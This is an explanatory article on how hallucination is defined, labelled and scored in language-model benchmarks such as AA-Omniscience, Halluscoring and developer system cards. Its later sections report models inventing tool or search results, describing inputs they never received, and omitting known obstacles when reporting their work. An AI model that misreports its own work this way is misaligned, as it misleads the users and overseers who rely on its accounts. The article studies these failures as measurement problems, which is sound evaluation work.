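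A clear rule doesn't help an annotator who lacks the necessary knowledge. In a trial run for *FaithBench*, the annotators struggled with summaries that used European sports terms. In the rewriting experiment, participants with a background in computer science deleted about 3,250 tokens each, while the others, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 4,070. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the humanities group knew more about the history and art in many of the questions. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing annotators who know the subject or giving them a reliable reference.

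Other disagreements concern only the boundaries of a span. In one of Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers, the annotations covered just the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". Annotators also treated brackets and percent signs inconsistently. Labeling whole claims or sentences would avoid most of these differences, but the labels would be less precise.

Finally, some cases are hard even for people who know the rule and the facts. Suppose an article reports that a company "let 50 workers go" and the summary says it "fired" them. Some readers will accept this as a paraphrase, while others will think it implies that the workers did something wrong. More training may not make them agree, and forcing a single label would hide a difference in how people read the sentence. Schmidtová and colleagues similarly argue that low agreement can reflect a subjective task rather than careless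 work.

### Does high agreement make a rule valid?

High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. The answer "1843, in Paris" passes under HalluScore's rules and fails under those for *HalluTruthQA-4K*, yet both datasets have kappas of at least 0.92.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* interprets its kappa of 0.92 as agreement on whether an answer contained a factual error, which is easier to decide than whether the model invented something. When the labelers also had to say what kind of hallucination it was, kappa fell to 0.86 for broad types and 0.80 for narrower ones. These values are still high, but the drop suggests that people find it easier to agree that an answer is wrong than to agree on how it is wrong.

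Evaluators still need labelers to agree reasonably well, since a label that depends mostly on who assigned it can't support a comparison between models. But whether the rule is valid depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to measure how often users receive false information, HalluScore's main label is too lenient toward "1843, in Paris", however consistently labelers apply it.

### Detectors on new questions and new models

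In *Halluscoring 2026*, teams used the human labels to train automatic detectors. They could use open models of up to 13 billion parameters but could not search for information. The organizers ranked the systems by AUC, which here is the chance that a system scores a random hallucinated answer above a random clean one.

The first test used new questions answered by models that also appeared in the training data. The winning team, REGLAT, had an AUC of 94.13% on the development set, which teams used to try out their systems, but only 77.17% on the final test. One of the organizers' baselines reached 76.39%, less than one percentage point lower.

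Unfamiliar questions only partly explain this drop. The development set mixed the two Arabic datasets, while the final test used only HalluScore, which has harder questions and a different rule for incorrect details. The published counts also imply 927 HalluScore questions across the training, development and test sets, but HalluScore has only 827. Either a count is wrong or some questions appear in more than one set, and that overlap could have inflated the development scores.

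In the second test, both the questions and the models that answered them were new. The best system, from the team NAMAA, had an AUC of 76.70%, slightly above its 75.80% on the development set. REGLAT's AUC fell from 79.21% to 74.50%. The development set for this test seems to have come entirely from HalluScore, which may be why these two teams' scores changed less.

Comparing these results directly with the annotators' kappas of 0.94 or more would be unfair, because the annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence, while most of the detectors had only the question and their own stored knowledge to judge an answer by. A separate part of the competition, in which systems had to detect hallucinations and then pick the correct answer from six options, suggests how much such help matters. On general knowledge, the teams' average combined score was about 79% when their systems were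 given the options before deciding whether the answer was hallucinated, and about 68% when they were given them only afterward.

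## How much does the definition change a model's hallucination rate?

Labelers who agree about every answer can still report very different hallucination rates. A rate depends on which answers the definition counts and on the total the evaluator divides by. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from its own knowledge, and the reference for each is a short stored answer. The labelers sort the answers into six groups:

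| Kind of answer | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing added | "1843." | 36 |
| Correct, with a true addition that is not in the reference | "1843, and she was Lord Byron's daughter." | 18 |
| Correct, with a false addition | "1843, in Paris." | 6 |
| Wrong and confident | "1834." | 20 |
| Wrong and hedged | "I'm not sure, perhaps 1834." | 5 |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | 15 |

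Five definitions give five rates for these answers:

| What counts as a hallucination | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false addition to a correct answer | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| A confident wrong answer | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Any confident false claim | (20 + 6) / 100 | 26% |
| Any claim that the reference does not support | (18 + 6 + 20 + 5) / 100 | 49% |
| A wrong core answer, as a share of wrong answers and abstentions | (20 + 5) / (20 + 5 + 15) | 62.5% |

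The highest rate, 62.5%, is more than ten times the lowest, 6%. The two have no answers in common, because the highest includes only answers that got the question wrong and the lowest includes only answers that got it right.

The 49% comes from the faithfulness criterion, and 18 of those 49 answers contain nothing false. The last rate is high mainly because it leaves the 60 correct answers out of the total. The 25 wrong answers are a quarter of everything the model wrote, but this definition divides them by 40. How the evaluator treats hedged answers matters less. If the five hedged answers counted as abstentions, the last rate would be 20/40, or 50%.

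Readers need the underlying counts to convert one of these percentages into another. If an evaluator publishes all six counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### A rate that leaves out correct answers

The last calculation is close to the one used in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search for information. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

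A second language model then puts each reply into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main scores are:

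- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The 100 answers above would have an accuracy of 60%, a hallucination rate of 62.5% and an index of 35. The six correct answers with false additions would pass, because the grader accepts any answer that fully contains the reference answer. The five hedged wrong answers would probably count as incorrect, since the "not attempted" class is only for replies that give no answer.

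A model can score well on accuracy and badly on hallucination rate because the two scores have different denominators. The table shows four models from the 2025 paper. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are approximate values calculated from the published scores. The last column does not account for partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
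|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy of the models tested, but its hallucination rate was three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's rate was lower because it declined more questions, and when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Someone who can look up whatever the model declines might still prefer Haiku.

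The current leaders show the same split. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%. That is more than twice Haiku's rate in 2025, although Haiku got nearly twice as large a share of the questions wrong. The two models took different versions of the test, but the newer version is harder.

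The lowest hallucination rate on the revised test is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort). This means that each model answered at most 4% of all the questions wrong, which is impressive if it also answered many correctly, but the rate alone doesn't show whether it did. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the best at 1%. A model of that size can probably answer few of the questions correctly, and a 1% rate means that it declined or partly answered nearly all the rest.

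A model can never lower this rate by answering a question instead of declining it. A wrong answer adds to the numerator. A correct answer removes a question from the denominator, which raises the rate if the model has made any mistakes. Suppose the model in the 100-answer example learned the answers to 11 of the questions it had got wrong and 11 that it had declined. It would then have 82 correct answers, 14 wrong ones and 4 abstentions. It would get more questions right and fewer wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 62.5% to 14/18, or 77.8%.

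Vague answers have a similar effect. If 10 of the model's 60 correct answers became only partially correct, its rate would fall from 62.5% (25/40) to 50% (25/50), even though its answers had got worse. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a shorter formula that compares incorrect answers only with abstentions. Under that formula, the rate would stay at 62.5%.

An advantage of the unusual denominator is that easy questions don't dilute the rate. If an evaluator added 100 questions that the model always answered correctly, the share of confident wrong answers would halve, from 20% to 10%, while the AA-Omniscience rate would stay at 62.5%. The revised test removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' index scores, but removing a question that a model had answered correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate.

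### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Artificial Analysis designed its index partly in response to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues. The paper argues that ordinary accuracy tests encourage the confident falsehoods that hallucination tests measure. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

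Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses will score higher on accuracy, so a developer who trains or selects models for accuracy will favor it. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

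OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and o4-mini declined 1%. The accuracy of gpt-5-thinking-mini could not have exceeded 48%, even if every answer it gave had been right.

The researchers propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is q then has an expected score of:

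q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would match a threshold of two thirds.)

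The penalty can reverse a ranking. The next table compares the model from the 100-answer example, which had 60 correct and 25 wrong answers, with a more cautious one that has 50 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 45 abstentions:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Original model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 35 | 45 |
| 75% | 3 | −15 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | −165 | 5 |

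The original model scores higher only if mistakes carry no penalty. The table assumes that each model gives the same answers at every threshold, but stating the threshold is meant to let a model adapt. Ideally, the original model would guess freely at 0 and decline most doubtful questions at 90%. The researchers call this behavioral calibration, and they acknowledge that existing models may not have it. A model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers can't use the threshold, however clearly the instructions state it.

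The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues describe an instruction to answer only if confident, which leaves unclear whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. Answering would raise its expected score on the index, while a cautious reading of the instruction would favor abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold because otherwise no single policy is best, and models lose points when their policy doesn't match the evaluator's unstated preference.

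They also doubt that another specialized test will change much while most leaderboards still reward guessing. They would rather add penalties to established tests, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's program fixes pass automated tests. AA-Omniscience is the kind of separate test they consider insufficient, although Artificial Analysis publishes its results alongside those of many other benchmarks.

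A penalty for wrong answers doesn't entirely remove the incentive problem, because it can overrate abstaining. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Jackson and colleagues respond that no model came close to this, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. On a harder test, or with a larger penalty, more models would score lower than one that never answered.

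Graders also have to force replies into a few classes. Kalai and colleagues admit that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", with no natural place for a hedged answer or one that leaves out a doubtful detail.

### The definition in theories of hallucination

The same paper tries to explain why models produce falsehoods even before developers train them on such tests. A model can't work out a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, if it has barely seen it. The researchers show that, under certain conditions, the hallucination rate after initial training should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

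This result holds whether "hallucination" means a false statement or one with no basis in the training data. The researchers assume that the training data contain no errors, so a false statement cannot have any basis in them.

An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala does depend on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this theory has no separate notion of truth. A statement is a fact if it can occur in the kind of documents the model learned from, and any other statement is a hallucination. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, such as a new and correct mathematical result. The theory's conclusion that models must hallucinate therefore doesn't predict how often they will say something false.

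### What developers count in their own tests

Companies that build models also publish hallucination results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. These cards cover several different failures, and companies don't always file the same failure under the same name:

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as a failure | Where the developer files it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagged conversations | Conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model | Any factual error in the new reply | Hallucination |
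| OpenAI, broken search tool | A task that normally needs a web search, with no working search tool | Not mentioning the problem in the final message | Deception |
| Anthropic, false premises | A question that assumes something untrue | Going along with the assumption | Honesty |
| Anthropic, missing capability | A request that needs a tool the model lacks | Acting as if it had used the tool | Input hallucination |
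| Anthropic, missing context | A request that relies on material the user did not supply | Acting as if the material were there | Input hallucination |

The OpenAI tests come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026. An October update for two related models uses the same headings. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the Anthropic tests.

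OpenAI's hallucination test counts any factual error, whatever caused it. The company also records whether the new model repeats the error that the user reported. If an earlier model wrote "1843, in Paris", the new one writes "1843, in Vienna", and both cities are wrong, the new reply is a hallucination by the first measure but not by the second.

The broken search test covers something closer to invention, since a model that has no search tool but reports what it "found" has made up a search. OpenAI calls this deception because the model misrepresents its own work, while Anthropic would probably call it an input hallucination. A change in this behavior could therefore show up in Anthropic's hallucination results but not in OpenAI's.

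Even for a single model, the rate depends on the type of request tested. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Claude Mythos Preview success rates of 80.0% for false premises, 84.8% for missing capabilities and 93.8% for missing context. If all other replies failed, the failure rates are 20.0%, 15.2% and 6.2%. The best earlier Claude models succeeded in 76.0%, 61.8% and 80.8% of cases, so most of the improvement was on requests with missing capabilities or context. According to the summary, earlier models often made up command-line or database results, while Mythos Preview explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

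Older models did much worse when an input was missing. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 86.7% of questions about images that the testers had deleted. An accuracy test with the images in place would not have revealed this.

OpenAI gives only relative results for its test with a broken search tool, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 models, whose system card appeared in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. These omissions could mislead users even if the newer models made no more factual errors than GPT-6 Astra.

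The choice of prompts also affects the hallucination rate. OpenAI warns that error rates on its flagged conversations should be much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations that had already led to mistakes. This selection may also favor new models. If some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test includes questions chosen because Sol had failed them, so a new model could score better than Sol without being more accurate in general.

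A model's hallucination rate can vary widely with the prompts used. In an OpenAI chart of models from the GPT-5 period, one model's rate with web browsing turned off was 2.3% on one set of prompts and 37.7% on another. The rate also depends on whether evaluators count claims or whole responses. AIgazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

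A reported hallucination rate sometimes changes for reasons that outsiders can't determine. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then restored the original ones by the next day. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and 79% lower in the temporary ones.

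OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and how the company runs the test. A two-point variation hardly matters for an accuracy of 80%, but it is about half of a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out the number of test items. Without that number, a reader can't work out how much of the change could be chance.

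### Does a confident-error score lose the distinction?

AA-Omniscience counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so it can't separate an invented figure from an ordinary mistake. Human labelers usually can't tell them apart either, because a wrong answer such as "1834" looks the same however the model arrived at it.

In exchange, the test is simple to run, because the grader only has to compare a short answer with a stored one, without guessing where the mistake came from. An engineer who uses the wrong value is misled whether the model invented it or misremembered it. The penalty also gives developers a reason to teach a model to decline when it is unsure, which should reduce both inventions and ordinary mistakes.

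The lost distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the model. Teaching the model to abstain should help if it was guessing, but much less if it learned a wrong date and nothing indicates the error.

The score also doesn't count made-up details that accompany a correct answer. Suppose 24 of the 36 bare correct answers in the 100-answer example each gained a made-up detail. The share of answers with a confident false claim would rise from 26% to 50%, but the model's AA-Omniscience accuracy, hallucination rate and index would all stay the same. Such details may not be common on AA-Omniscience, because its questions ask for exact, short answers, but leaving them out limits what the rate can show about a model's longer answers.

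Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in another of its tests, a set of 120 legal tasks called Harvey LAB-AA. Graders check each document a model produces against the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. An otherwise good contract summary with an invented clause would therefore get no credit, whereas AA-Omniscience would not penalize a model for adding an invented detail to a correct answer.

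Tests with missing material come closest to measuring invention alone. If the user never attached a file, a model that describes the file can't have misread it, so a labeler doesn't have to work out how the error arose. But the grading rule still has to check for made-up content. In OpenAI's broken search test, a model could answer correctly from memory and fail only because it didn't mention that the search tool was unavailable.
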